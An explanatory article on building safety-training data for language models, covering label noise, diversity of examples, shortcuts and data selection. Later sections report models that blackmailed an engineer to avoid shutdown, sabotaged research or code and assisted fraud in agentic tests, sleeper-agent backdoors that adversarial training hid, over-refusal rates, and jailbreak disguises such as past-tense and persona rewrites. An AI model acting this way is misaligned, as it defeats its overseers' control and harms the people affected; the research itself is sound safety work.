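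Sometimes the developer's policy doesn't settle which label is right. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) read through some of the apparent errors their small safety classifier made on five public tests. A few labels looked plainly wrong, such as an "unsafe" label on a question about how to "wipe out the competition". Others depended on missing context, such as the label on "Yes, that is the one", a fragment of a longer conversation. One test counted people's accounts of their own injuries or past self-harm as unsafe, and whether it should is a question of policy. The paper gives no error rates. It covers only items where the classifier disagreed with the label, and wrong labels are more common among those than in the tests as a whole.

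### Why random flips do limited damage

Suppose that a model gives either the correct response to a prompt or the wrong one. Write σ(z) for its probability of giving the correct one, where z is the log-odds. A correct label gives the loss −log σ(z), whose slope with respect to z is σ(z) − 1. A flipped label gives the loss −log(1 − σ(z)), whose slope is σ(z). If a share r of the labels are flipped, the expected slope is

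(1 − r) · (σ(z) − 1) + r · σ(z) = σ(z) − (1 − r)

On average, training stops changing z when this slope reaches zero, at σ(z) = 1 − r. With 10% of labels flipped, the model's confidence in the correct response therefore stops at 90%. With perfect labels, it would keep rising towards 100%.

The lost confidence may not matter for a safety classifier. A classifier that outputs the likelier label gives the same verdict at 90% confidence as at 99%, so in principle random flips change no verdicts until half the labels are wrong. But a chat model usually samples its responses, so one that fitted these labels exactly would answer a tenth of the harmful requests it was supposed to decline. The calculation also holds for DPO, where z is β times the difference between the two log-ratios in the loss. Flips then limit how far training can separate the preferred response from the rejected one.

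This reasoning assumes the model can't predict which labels are wrong. A large model that sees the same examples many times can memorise individual wrong labels. More importantly, r has to be the same for every kind of prompt. Suppose a judge mislabels 80% of one unusual kind of request that makes up 1% of the data. If the other labels are correct, the overall error rate is only 0.8%, but r is 80% for that kind of request, and the model learns to give the wrong response to it 80% of the time.

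If a policy is unclear enough that 70% of annotators would label a request harmful and the rest would not, a classifier trained on their labels will predict a 70% probability that the request is harmful. This accurately reflects their disagreement, so collecting more labels from the same people will not change the prediction.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) report an early test on language models in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They corrupted preference pairs at rates from 5% to 50% and used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies. A much larger reward model served as the ground truth, both for the correct preferences and for measuring how often the trained model's output beat that of the model before DPO.

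When fewer than 30% of the preferences were wrong, adding 10 percentage points of errors lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the preferences were wrong, and did harm only when they were completely random.

The slope may explain why the decline speeds up. For an undecided model, σ(z) is ½, so the average push in the right direction is ½ − r. Raising r from 0 to 10% removes a fifth of that push, while raising it from 40% to 50% removes all that is left.

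Gao, Alon and Metzler also tested two kinds of error that are more common when the two responses are similar in quality. One directly raised the chance of a wrong preference for such pairs, and the other added random error to each response's score. At the same overall error rate, both did about as much damage as random flips. A judge with a blind spot can mislabel most pairs of a particular kind, but these experiments didn't test that, because in all three cases the better response was still more likely than not to win each comparison.

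*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested random label flips on safety classifiers. LeanGuard, which has 395 million parameters, and T5, a smaller model, both learned from the same set of about 127,000 labelled examples. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Training labels flipped | LeanGuard | T5 |
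|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.0 | 80.0 |
| 10% | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| 20% | 81.5 | 77.0 |
| 30% | 80.6 | 75.4 |

LeanGuard lost 0.81 F1 points for every 10% of labels flipped, and T5 lost 1.55. These small losses fit the calculation, since F1 depends only on the classifier's verdicts, not its confidence. Its exact confidence matters more when the threshold is stricter than 50%, which many operators choose to limit false alarms. Na reports only F1 for the noisy runs, and each of LeanGuard's figures comes from a single run.

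Neither experiment shows that safety training can tolerate 20% or 30% of labels being wrong when the errors are the kind real judges make. Those errors cluster on requests near the boundary between harmful and harmless, and they often go in the same direction.

### How selection concentrates errors

Choosing difficult examples makes this clustering worse. Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts labelled harmless, of which 100 (1%) are actually harmful. If the developer selects the 500 prompts that a safety-trained model refuses most often, and these include 80 of the harmful ones, then 16% of the selected prompts are mislabelled, compared with about 0.2% of the remaining 9,500.

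All 500 selected prompts come with helpful answers, including the 80 that the model should decline. The model can learn to decline those only from correctly labelled harmful examples elsewhere in the training data. If those examples include 240 requests of the same kind, a quarter of the labels for that kind are wrong, and the model's refusal rate settles at about 75%. If they include only 20, four-fifths of the labels are wrong, and the model learns to answer most such requests.

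The same concentration makes errors easier to find. A person who checks the 500 selected prompts will see 80 of the 100 errors, while a random 500 would contain about five.

### Subtracting the expected error

Even if nobody can check individual labels, a developer can correct for the average error rate. *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (Chuang, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) does this for negatives drawn at random. If t is the chance that a random item belongs to the anchor's class, the average over all items is t times the average over the anchor's class plus (1 − t) times the average over true negatives. Rearranging this gives the average over true negatives, which is used in the loss. The method estimates the overall average from random items and the average over the anchor's class from the positive.

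In the standard loss, −log[P/(P + S)], P is exp(s₊/τ) and S is the sum of exp(sⱼ/τ) over the N negatives. The debiased loss replaces S with

S′ = (S − N · t · P) / (1 − t)

and never lets S′ fall below N · exp(−1/τ), the smallest total that N negatives could produce. Without that minimum, the subtraction could leave a negative number inside the logarithm.

In the earlier example, the positive has similarity 0.8, the negatives have similarities 0.7, 0.3 and 0.0, and the temperature is 0.5. If t is 10%, the correction lowers the negatives' total from 6.9 to 6.0, raises the pull on the positive from 1.16 to 1.40, and raises the push on the hardest negative from 0.69 to 0.82. The corrected loss therefore still pushes mislabelled negatives away, but it also pulls harder on the positive, which on average makes up for the wrong pushes on other members of the positive's class.

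The correction improved accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on the image dataset STL10 and by one point on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. It also helped on four of six sentence tasks. Chuang and colleagues assume that t is the same for every class, and a developer must estimate t or try several values. *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) lets t vary between samples. *I-Con* (2025) argues that the altered shares no longer form a true probability distribution, and proposes making the targets less certain instead.

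Selecting examples for difficulty makes any correction based on the average error rate unreliable. In the example of the 10,000 prompts, a developer who corrected for a 1% error rate would greatly underestimate the errors in the selected 500, where the rate is 16%.

### Checking hard negatives in text retrieval

Search researchers have more experience with this problem than safety researchers do. They train a network to place a query close to passages that answer it and far from other passages. A typical dataset marks one or two correct passages per query, and developers take hard negatives from the other passages that a search system ranks highly. Many of these unmarked passages also answer the query.

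*RocketQA* (2020) attributed the trouble with such negatives to these unmarked answers. It filtered them out with a cross-encoder, a slower and more accurate model that reads the query and passage together. The survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) notes that RocketQA's performance fell quickly without the filter.

Language models later made it practical to relabel the negatives. *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to look for mislabelled negatives in about 680,000 training examples, each with a query, its correct passages and its hard negatives. The stronger and more expensive GPT-4o then checked the flagged examples. By this count, 67% of examples in MS MARCO, the largest of the seven datasets, contained at least one mislabelled negative, compared with fewer than 3% in SciDocsRR.

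They compared three responses to a mislabelled negative: discarding the whole example, discarding only the negative, and relabelling the negative as a correct passage. *ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combined the last two. An open model, Qwen3-32B, copied out the part of each passage that best answered the query, or reported that there was none, and then ranked the extracts. Choi and colleagues relabelled a negative as correct if its extract ranked above the one from the passage already marked correct, dropped it if its extract ranked lower, and kept it as a negative if it had no extract.

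The table shows results for the same small retrieval model, E5. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results.

| Treatment of mislabelled negatives | All 16 test sets | The 7 least like the training data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.508 | 0.425 |
| Discard the whole example (Thakur and colleagues) | 0.506 | 0.423 |
| Discard the negative (Thakur and colleagues) | 0.511 | 0.431 |
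| Relabel it as correct (Thakur and colleagues) | 0.515 | 0.445 |
| Relabel clear cases, drop borderline ones (Choi and colleagues) | 0.521 | 0.446 |

Discarding whole examples did slightly worse than doing nothing, probably because it removed more than half the training data. Relabelling also turns each corrected passage into another example of a good answer for the network, which discarding can't do. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, relabelling alone scored 0.511 and dropping alone 0.510, so most of their gain came from combining the two.

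The gains depended on the judge model. When Choi and colleagues used the smaller Qwen3-8B, the score fell to 0.501, lower than with the data left unchanged. The smaller model relabelled or dropped seven of every ten negatives, compared with about four for Qwen3-32B, so it probably discarded many useful ones.

Even the better judges often disagreed with people. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was 0.37 for Qwen3-32B and 0.31 for Qwen3-8B. Thakur and colleagues measured 0.39 for GPT-4o on a different sample. In one case, for a query about which of two named magazines was about food, GPT-4o wrongly accepted passages about other food magazines as correct answers.

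### Labels made for another purpose

A label can also be right for the question its annotators answered but wrong for a later developer's purpose. Kumar and colleagues wanted pairs in which the preferred response was safe and the rejected one unsafe. They had GPT-4o-mini judge every response in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from HH-RLHF, two public datasets that developers often use for safety training. It judged 82.2% of the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF to be unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF to be safe.

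According to Kumar and colleagues, the labels were not meant to record what the researchers needed. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred response is the safer of the two, but both may be harmful. In HH-RLHF, the rejected response is the less helpful one, which may be a proper refusal, as in one pair where it declines to give out a senator's home address.

Kumar and colleagues describe the PKU-SafeRLHF labels as "effectively inverted", but their own figures suggest that true inversions are rare. Their published percentages, together with the share of pairs they kept, determine how many pairs fall into each of four groups:

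| Preferred response | Rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Most PKU-SafeRLHF pairs compare two unsafe responses. The preference may well be correct, but DPO teaches the model to favour a harmful answer over a worse one, and neither response shows it how to decline. Most HH-RLHF pairs compare two safe responses, so they teach the model to be helpful but teach it little about harm.

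The more serious problem in HH-RLHF is that nearly a fifth of the few pairs contrasting a safe response with an unsafe one have the unsafe response labelled as preferred, compared with about 2% in PKU-SafeRLHF. The exact shares are uncertain because the judge tends to rate unsafe responses as safe.

Kumar and colleagues kept only the 10,931 pairs in the top row. They later tried a set four times as large, built from the human safety labels in BeaverTails, another public collection. Llama 3 8B gave harmful responses to 72% of test prompts after ordinary DPO on the larger set, compared with about 24% after training on the audited pairs. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 59% and 33%. Kumar and colleagues suspect the BeaverTails labels are noisier. The larger set also covered only 4,617 different prompts, so a lack of variety may have contributed.

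### Dropping, relabelling, voting and robust losses

The simplest remedy is to drop doubtful examples, but it leaves less data. Gao, Alon and Metzler kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality. When errors were concentrated among pairs of similar quality, their best setting improved the results even though it removed more than half the pairs. Filtering did not help with random label flips, which are as common among clear cases as among close ones, and stricter filtering did harm because too little data remained. The researchers measured the difference in quality with the same reward model that defined the correct answers, so a developer with an imperfect judge should expect a smaller gain.

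In safety training, the examples with doubtful labels are also the valuable ones, because they show the model where the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts lies. A filter that removes every prompt on which judges hesitate will remove many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, along with the mislabelled ones.

Relabelling keeps those examples but needs a judge more accurate than the original labeller. It also takes more work in safety than in retrieval, where a mislabelled passage only needs a new label. A developer who finds a harmful prompt among the harmless ones has to replace its helpful answer with a refusal. Swapping the two responses would correct the inverted DPO pairs in Kumar and colleagues' audit, but the pairs with two unsafe responses would need a new, safe response.

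Voting reduces errors that judges make independently. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, though labelling costs three times as much. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. Sampling one judge repeatedly is therefore a poor substitute for using different judges. When Na sampled a safety classifier's written reasoning several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs, so voting corrected errors on at most that share of inputs.

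Split votes are also useful, because they can reveal a request that the policy doesn't cover. A person can then decide the case and clarify the policy. Some classifiers have a separate label for such requests. Qwen3Guard, for example, can label a text "controversial" instead of safe or unsafe.

The remaining option is to leave the labels alone and change the loss. If a developer knows the flip rate r, and L(y) is the loss for the given label and L(ȳ) the loss for the opposite one, the corrected loss is

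[ (1 − r) · L(y) − r · L(ȳ) ] / (1 − 2r)

The corrected loss has an expected slope of σ(z) − 1, the same as with perfect labels, but the training signal is less stable. At a flip rate of 40%, a correct label gives a slope of σ(z) − 3 and a flipped one gives σ(z) + 2, so the two largely cancel and training needs many more examples to average out the difference. Like the debiased contrastive loss, this correction fails if errors are more common among some kinds of prompt than others.

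Other losses don't require a known error rate. Label smoothing lowers the target for the given label slightly, for example from 100% to 90%. This stops the model from becoming too confident, but a wrong label still pushes a confident model with a strength of 0.9, down from about 1. Generalised cross-entropy weakens the push much more. Ordinary training pushes with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the label. Generalised cross-entropy multiplies that strength by p raised to a power, often 0.7, so when p is 1%, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.04.

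A model will often assign a low probability to a wrong label, but also to the correct label of a difficult counterexample. A loss that ignores low-probability labels will therefore also ignore many of the examples that a developer selected because the model gets them wrong. Hard negative sampling does nearly the opposite, giving such examples extra weight.

The few available tests of methods for limiting the damage from wrong labels are not encouraging. Gao, Alon and Metzler tried keeping the model closer to its starting point and randomly switching off parts of the network during training. Neither helped in general, and both sometimes made the results worse. On LeanGuard, label smoothing left the average F1 score at 82.9, while generalised cross-entropy lowered it to 81.8. Na tested these two losses only on the original, fairly clean labels, so the results don't measure how much they would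 help on a set with many errors.

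## What the examples must vary

A model can learn the wrong rule from a training set whose labels are all correct. If every harmful example is long and every harmless one is short, the model can classify them all correctly by length alone. Developers guard against this by varying the examples, which can differ in at least six ways.

| What varies | For a request about burglary |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Burgle", "break into" or "get inside while they're away" |
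| Type of harm | Fraud or harassment instead of burglary |
| Form | A question, an instruction or a request for a story |
| Length | One line, or a page of background with the request at the end |
| Language | English or Swahili |
| Setting | A chat, or work as an agent that can send emails and run programs |

Common diversity scores such as Self-BLEU measure only how much the wording varies. A thousand differently worded questions about burglary would score well, even though they cover one type of harm in one form and one language.

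### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training without being the reason for it. Any feature that the harmful examples share and the harmless ones lack can become a shortcut. Refusal triggers, the harmless parts of harmful requests, are shortcuts. Jailbreak style was also a shortcut for the model that Jiang and colleagues trained on the harmful half of WildJailbreak.

In a model with two weights, for example, prompt length can affect refusals more than harm does. One weight multiplies a length feature, which is +1 for a long prompt and −1 for a short one. The other multiplies a harm feature, which the model represents only weakly, at +0.2 for a harmful prompt and −0.2 for a harmless one. The refusal score is the sum of the two products, and the sigmoid function σ converts it to a probability of refusal. Both weights start at zero. The developer trains the model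 to refuse long harmful prompts and answer short harmless ones, so every example increases the length weight five times as much as the harm weight. The table gives the refusal rates once the model is 99% confident on its training data.

| Prompt | In the training data? | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Long, harmful | Yes | 99% |
| Short, harmless | Yes | 1% |
| Long, harmless | No | 98.6% |
| Short, harmful | No | 1.4% |

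The model has learned almost nothing about harm, yet a test with the same mix of prompts would give it a nearly perfect score.

A few exceptions correct the model only slowly. Suppose that one harmful prompt in 20 is short and one harmless prompt in 20 is long. Length still predicts the label 95% of the time, so the model soon refuses about 95% of long prompts and 5% of short ones, regardless of what they ask for. Further training would eventually correct this reliance on length, because only the harm feature fits every example, but the harm weight grows slowly because the feature is weak. If half the prompts of each kind are long, the updates to the length weight cancel from the first step, as they do for the shared features of a boundary pair, and the model learns only about harm.

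A feature that never varies causes a different problem. If all the harmful and harmless examples are in English, the model can't use language as a shortcut for telling them apart, but the data also doesn't determine how it should respond in Swahili. Its response will depend on whether pretraining taught it to represent a request similarly in both languages. A developer therefore needs to vary both the harmful and the harmless examples, and in the same ways.

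### Varying one thing at a time

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of phrasing the requests in training examples as questions or as instructions. They took 2,000 questions from a public red-teaming collection and had GPT-3.5 write safe responses, most of them refusals. GPT-3.5 also turned each question into an instruction, so that a question about how to break into a house became a request for a step-by-step guide. They then trained LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, on the questions, the instructions or an equal mix of both.

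The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on instructions, although the underlying requests were the same. Models trained on a mix of both gave safer responses than those trained on questions alone. Even without safety training, a model usually replied safely when Bianchi and colleagues asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it produced unsafe text when instructed to argue for the claim. They made many of their test prompts by adding stock phrases, so the tests cover only a few of the forms that real requests take.

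In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested wording, type of harm and jailbreak tactic in separate experiments. They had a model without safety training play thousands of invented characters and write the harmful requests each might make. The resulting set, TRIDENT-Core, pairs 26,311 requests with safe responses. A second set, TRIDENT-Edge, has 18,773 examples, many with requests disguised by one of six jailbreak methods. All the experiments below fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The attack success rates count only responses that GPT-4o-mini scored five out of five for harm, so they are lower than a looser count would be.

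TRIDENT tested the effect of varied wording by comparing its TRIDENT-Core dataset with two less varied versions. In the first, a model rewrote the requests in simpler vocabulary. The second consisted of requests selected for their similarity to one another. The average attack success rate across seven tests was 27% before training, 19% after training on either of the less varied sets, and 12% after training on the original. All three sets had 3,000 examples, so size doesn't explain the gap, but other differences may explain part of it. Requests with similar wording often share a subject, so the second set may have covered fewer types of harm. Simplifying the vocabulary could also have made some requests in the first set vaguer or less harmful.

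Wu and colleagues tested variety in type of harm by comparing a set of requests from only two of their 14 categories with a set from all 14. The sets had the same number of examples, with prompts of similar length. Both made the model safer in every category. The narrow set worked slightly better in its own two categories, because it had more examples of each, and worse in the others. Some of what a model learns about refusing therefore carries over between types of harm, but not enough for a narrow set to replace a broad one well.

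The jailbreak experiment used three sets of the same underlying requests, which differed only in how the requests were disguised. One set put every request in the past tense. Another used ReNeLLM, which paraphrases, restructures and misspells requests. The third took the requests from TRIDENT-Edge, which disguises them with a mixture of six methods.

| Disguise in training | XSTest, in the past tense | AdvBench, in the style of a persona | DAN | JailbreakV |
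|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 41% | 44% | 49% | 45% |
| Past tense only | 12% | 49% | 30% | 28% |
| ReNeLLM only | 20% | 36% | 26% | 24% |
| Six methods | 3% | 9% | 20% | 19% |

A model trained only on past-tense requests resisted that disguise much better, but had no protection against requests in the style of a persona. The mixed set did best on every test in the table, but past tense and persona style were both among its six methods, so its results in the first two columns are less impressive than they look. DAN and JailbreakV, two public collections of jailbreaks, are a fairer test of unfamiliar disguises, and on those the mixed set beat ReNeLLM by only five or six points.

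Difficulty may also explain some of the advantage. When Wu and colleagues built TRIDENT-Edge, they replaced a plain request with a disguised one only if the disguise got past Llama 3.1 8B. If they didn't apply the same filter to the two single-method sets, the mixed set was harder as well as more varied.

The evidence on language is thinner. Translating TRIDENT-Core's requests into less common languages raised attack success on six of the seven models that Wu and colleagues attacked, for instance from 18% to 40% on Mistral 7B. Evidently, models don't always refuse in one language what they refuse in another. Training on many languages may not be the only remedy. On SC-Safety, a set of Chinese prompts, attack success fell from 35% to 8% after training on either the mixed set, which included translations, or the ReNeLLM set, though none of the experiments varied language alone.

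Even a collection that looks broad may concentrate on a few types of harm. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort the requests from TRIDENT-Core and six other collections into 100 types, then calculated each collection's entropy, which measures how evenly its requests are spread across the types. TRIDENT-Core's entropy equals that of an even spread over 74 types, compared with 45 for their sample of WildJailbreak and 34 for the narrowest collection.

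### Covering more with fewer examples

Adding more examples can cover more variations, but it can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions, with safe responses, to 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Adding 100 made the models' responses less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 brought a substantial improvement with no clear loss on general tests. With 2,000, LLaMA 7B refused more than half of 50 harmless questions from an early version of XSTest.

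Safety training can use more than 2,000 harmful examples without causing much over-refusal. Jiang and colleagues used far more, and over-refusal stayed low because half of their safety data was harmless. The data Bianchi and colleagues used contained no harmless look-alikes, and they suspected that models trained this way learn a wording shortcut by overfitting to the vocabulary of harmful requests.

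Nobody can cover every combination of variations. Ten types of harm, four forms, three lengths, five languages and two settings give 1,200 combinations, and each needs a harmful and a harmless version in several wordings. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for a small set of examples that covers as many kinds of risk as possible.

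They measured coverage with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large list, many of which match recognisable ideas. One feature on their list, for example, responds to biological weapons and another to copyright. The method has three steps:

1. Run each prompt through Llama 3.1 8B and record every feature that becomes active anywhere in the prompt.
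2. Keep the features that are active in a larger share of harmful prompts than of ordinary Alpaca instructions.
3. Choose prompts one at a time, each time taking the one that adds the most uncovered features per word.

For the second step, each feature j gets a score

Score(j) = log[ pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ) ] − log[ qⱼ/(1 − qⱼ) ]

where pⱼ is the share of harmful prompts that activate the feature and qⱼ is the share of ordinary ones. Li and colleagues keep every feature with a positive score. They chose log-odds so that rare features could score highly. A feature active in 2% of harmful prompts and 0.1% of ordinary ones scores 3.0, while one active in 60% and 50% scores only 0.4. But the score is positive whenever pⱼ is larger than qⱼ, so the log-odds affect only how the method breaks ties between prompts. The rule also admits features with little connection to harm, such as references to health statistics.

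The third step picks the prompt x with the highest value of

(number of kept features in x that no chosen prompt has covered) / (number of words in x)

Without the division, the method would favour long prompts, because more words activate more features. One prompt near the top of the corrected ranking is a 17-word question about escaping punishment for corporate fraud. The prompt at the bottom is a 212-word request for help justifying violent protest, and most of those words are background.

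To test the correction, Li and colleagues used each of five methods to choose 1,200 harmful examples from TRIDENT-Core. K-means groups prompts by overall meaning, and the least-coverage method chooses prompts that add few features. The model was Llama 3.1 8B trained on Alpaca, with no safety training. The table averages the unsafe response rates on two public tests, S-Eval and SALAD-Bench, which both include plain requests and jailbreaks.

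| How they chose the 1,200 examples | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.8% | 22.0% |
| Least coverage | 4.5% | 24.1% |
| K-means | 5.1% | 21.1% |
| Most new features | 6.8% | 14.3% |
| Most new features per word | 4.3% | 13.7% |

Choosing examples for their features alone helped against jailbreaks but made the model worse on plain requests, probably because it selected mostly long prompts. When the prompts were also divided by length, the model still resisted jailbreaks better and no longer got worse on plain requests.

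Li and colleagues take the poor result for least coverage as evidence that coverage matters, but it is weak evidence because that set did about as well as a random one (13.2% unsafe responses across all six measures, compared with 13.1%). It did better on plain requests and worse on jailbreaks, as one would expect if the method mostly chose short prompts. Length therefore seems to explain some of the results in the table, and coverage probably explains the rest, because the corrected method did well on both kinds of request.

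### 2,400 examples against 262,000

The final dataset, LIS, combines 1,200 harmful examples that the method chose from TRIDENT-Edge with 1,200 harmless look-alikes. Li and colleagues made the look-alikes by choosing prompts from OR-Bench in the same way and having several models rewrite them to look more harmful. They trained two models on LIS and on other sets, with identical settings. Each figure in the table averages several tests. The combined score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if both error rates are low.

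| Model | Training set | Examples | Unsafe responses | Over-refusal | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | LIS | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 67.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TRIDENT-Edge, random part | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% | 64.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | LIS | 2,400 | 9.7% | 15.9% | 87.1 |
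| Qwen3.5-9B | WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 10.1% | 28.5% | 79.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 2.8% | 40.4% | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TRIDENT-Edge, random part | 2,400 | 5.1% | 35.4% | 76.9 |

LIS had the best combined score on both models, but it was not the safest set. Qwen3.5-9B gave unsafe responses to 26.2% of S-Eval's jailbreaks after training on LIS and 8.8% after training on all of TRIDENT-Edge. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 12.5% and 7.3%. TRIDENT contains no harmless examples, so models trained on it resist jailbreaks partly because they refuse more readily in general.

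The look-alikes account for much of LIS's lead over TRIDENT. When Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 2,400 harmful examples chosen by their method, with no look-alikes, over-refusal rose to 56% and the combined score fell to 60.3, below even the score for the random part of TRIDENT-Edge. These comparisons are therefore weaker evidence about how to choose harmful examples than the test with 1,200 examples.

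WildJailbreak does include harmless examples, so it is a better comparison, but whether LIS beats it depends on which tests are counted. On FalseReject, Llama 3.1 8B refused 10.5% of harmless prompts after training with LIS and 48.7% after training with WildJailbreak. Li and colleagues modelled their way of writing look-alikes on FalseReject's, so that test is probably the one most similar to their training data. Without it, Llama 3.1 8B's average over-refusal is 32.0% with LIS and 23.5% with WildJailbreak, and WildJailbreak has the higher combined score, 82.4 to 79.5. On Qwen3.5-9B, LIS still has the higher combined score without FalseReject, 86.1 to 83.8. Li and colleagues may also have put WildJailbreak at a disadvantage by leaving out the general instruction data that its makers mixed with it.

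The comparison does show that the choice of examples can matter more than a hundredfold difference in size. Adding more harmful examples also brought diminishing returns. On prompts held back from TRIDENT-Edge, the rate of unsafe responses fell from 2.75% with 600 harmful examples to 1.0% with 1,000 and 0.7% with 1,800. But those test prompts came from the same source as the training examples, and a model can stop improving on familiar prompts long before it learns to handle unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues also warn that such a small set may miss extreme cases.

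### From one setting to another

Setting is the hardest dimension to cover, because an agent can do harm without anyone making a harmful request. In 2025, Anthropic placed its own and other companies' models as agents in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the problem in Claude 4 largely to its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. Because the setting barely varied, the training gave the model little guidance on how to act as an agent.

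The natural response was to train on similar dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate thousands of scenarios in which an agent could reach its goal by unethical means, kept only transcripts in which the agent behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of them. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three kinds of test dilemma, involving blackmail, sabotaged research and framing someone for a crime.

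| Fine-tuning data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasons | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | About 1% |
| Advice to users on ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite | 19% |

Training on good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, even though the training scenarios closely resembled the test. Training on responses that also explained the choice in ethical terms worked much better. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it in a chat, yet 3 million tokens of this data matched the result from about 85 million tokens of agent scenarios.

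The larger difference appeared on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Training on similar dilemmas lowered misbehaviour on the test but not on these audits, where the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, followed the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on similar dilemmas and its blackmail rate came close to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

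The advice data works more because of its responses than its prompts. In the last step of making the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, almost as high as with no training. Evidently, a new setting isn't enough if the responses don't convey a principle that applies in other settings.

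Documents can convey principles too. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on generated texts about the constitution and on fictional stories of AIs that behave well, none of them about blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Further reinforcement learning did not erase the improvement.

Their closest test of setting itself used reinforcement learning. They left the users' harmful requests unchanged but added descriptions of tools and used longer, more varied system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a chat). Although the tools were never useful for the request, the model improved slightly but significantly faster on the agent dilemmas. The experiment changed tools and system prompts together, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

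### What training can leave untouched

Adversarial training can even conceal a problem. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models to respond with hostility whenever a prompt contained a particular string of characters. They then found prompts without the string that also produced hostility, and trained the models to respond normally to those. This taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they stopped responding with hostility to prompts without the string but continued to do so when it appeared.

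This could happen because the string was absent from every new example, so the shortcut "behave well unless the string appears" fitted all of them. Only an example that contained the string could have contradicted that rule, and a developer who doesn't know about a trigger has no reason to write an example that includes it. Hubinger and colleagues planted the rule themselves, so their experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces such a rule.

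Evidence from 2026 on how far safety training carries over is mixed. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update came from the same company as Kutasov and colleagues' results, seven months later. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* four further failures in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

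Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, all ten problems already had good tests, and making a fix for deception work on another test of deception is easier than preventing a failure nobody has described.

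The starting model also matters. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that used reinforcement learning to encourage traits such as truthfulness. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the improvement extended to subjects outside the training data and to general alignment tests. Results were much weaker on other models, perhaps because the newer ones had less room to improve or needed better data.

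Some of the disagreement may come from how different the tests are from the training data. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the problem to training a network to recognise forks. A new fork of a similar design, seen from a familiar angle, is a new example but an easy one. A wooden fork with two prongs, seen from below through a glass table, tests much more. For a comparable test in safety training, a developer could withhold one whole kind of example, such as all agent transcripts or all prompts in a particular language, and use it only for evaluation. This would measure how much the model had learned about harm in general, but it would leave a known gap in the training data until the test was over.

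## Harmless look-alikes and the answers paired with them

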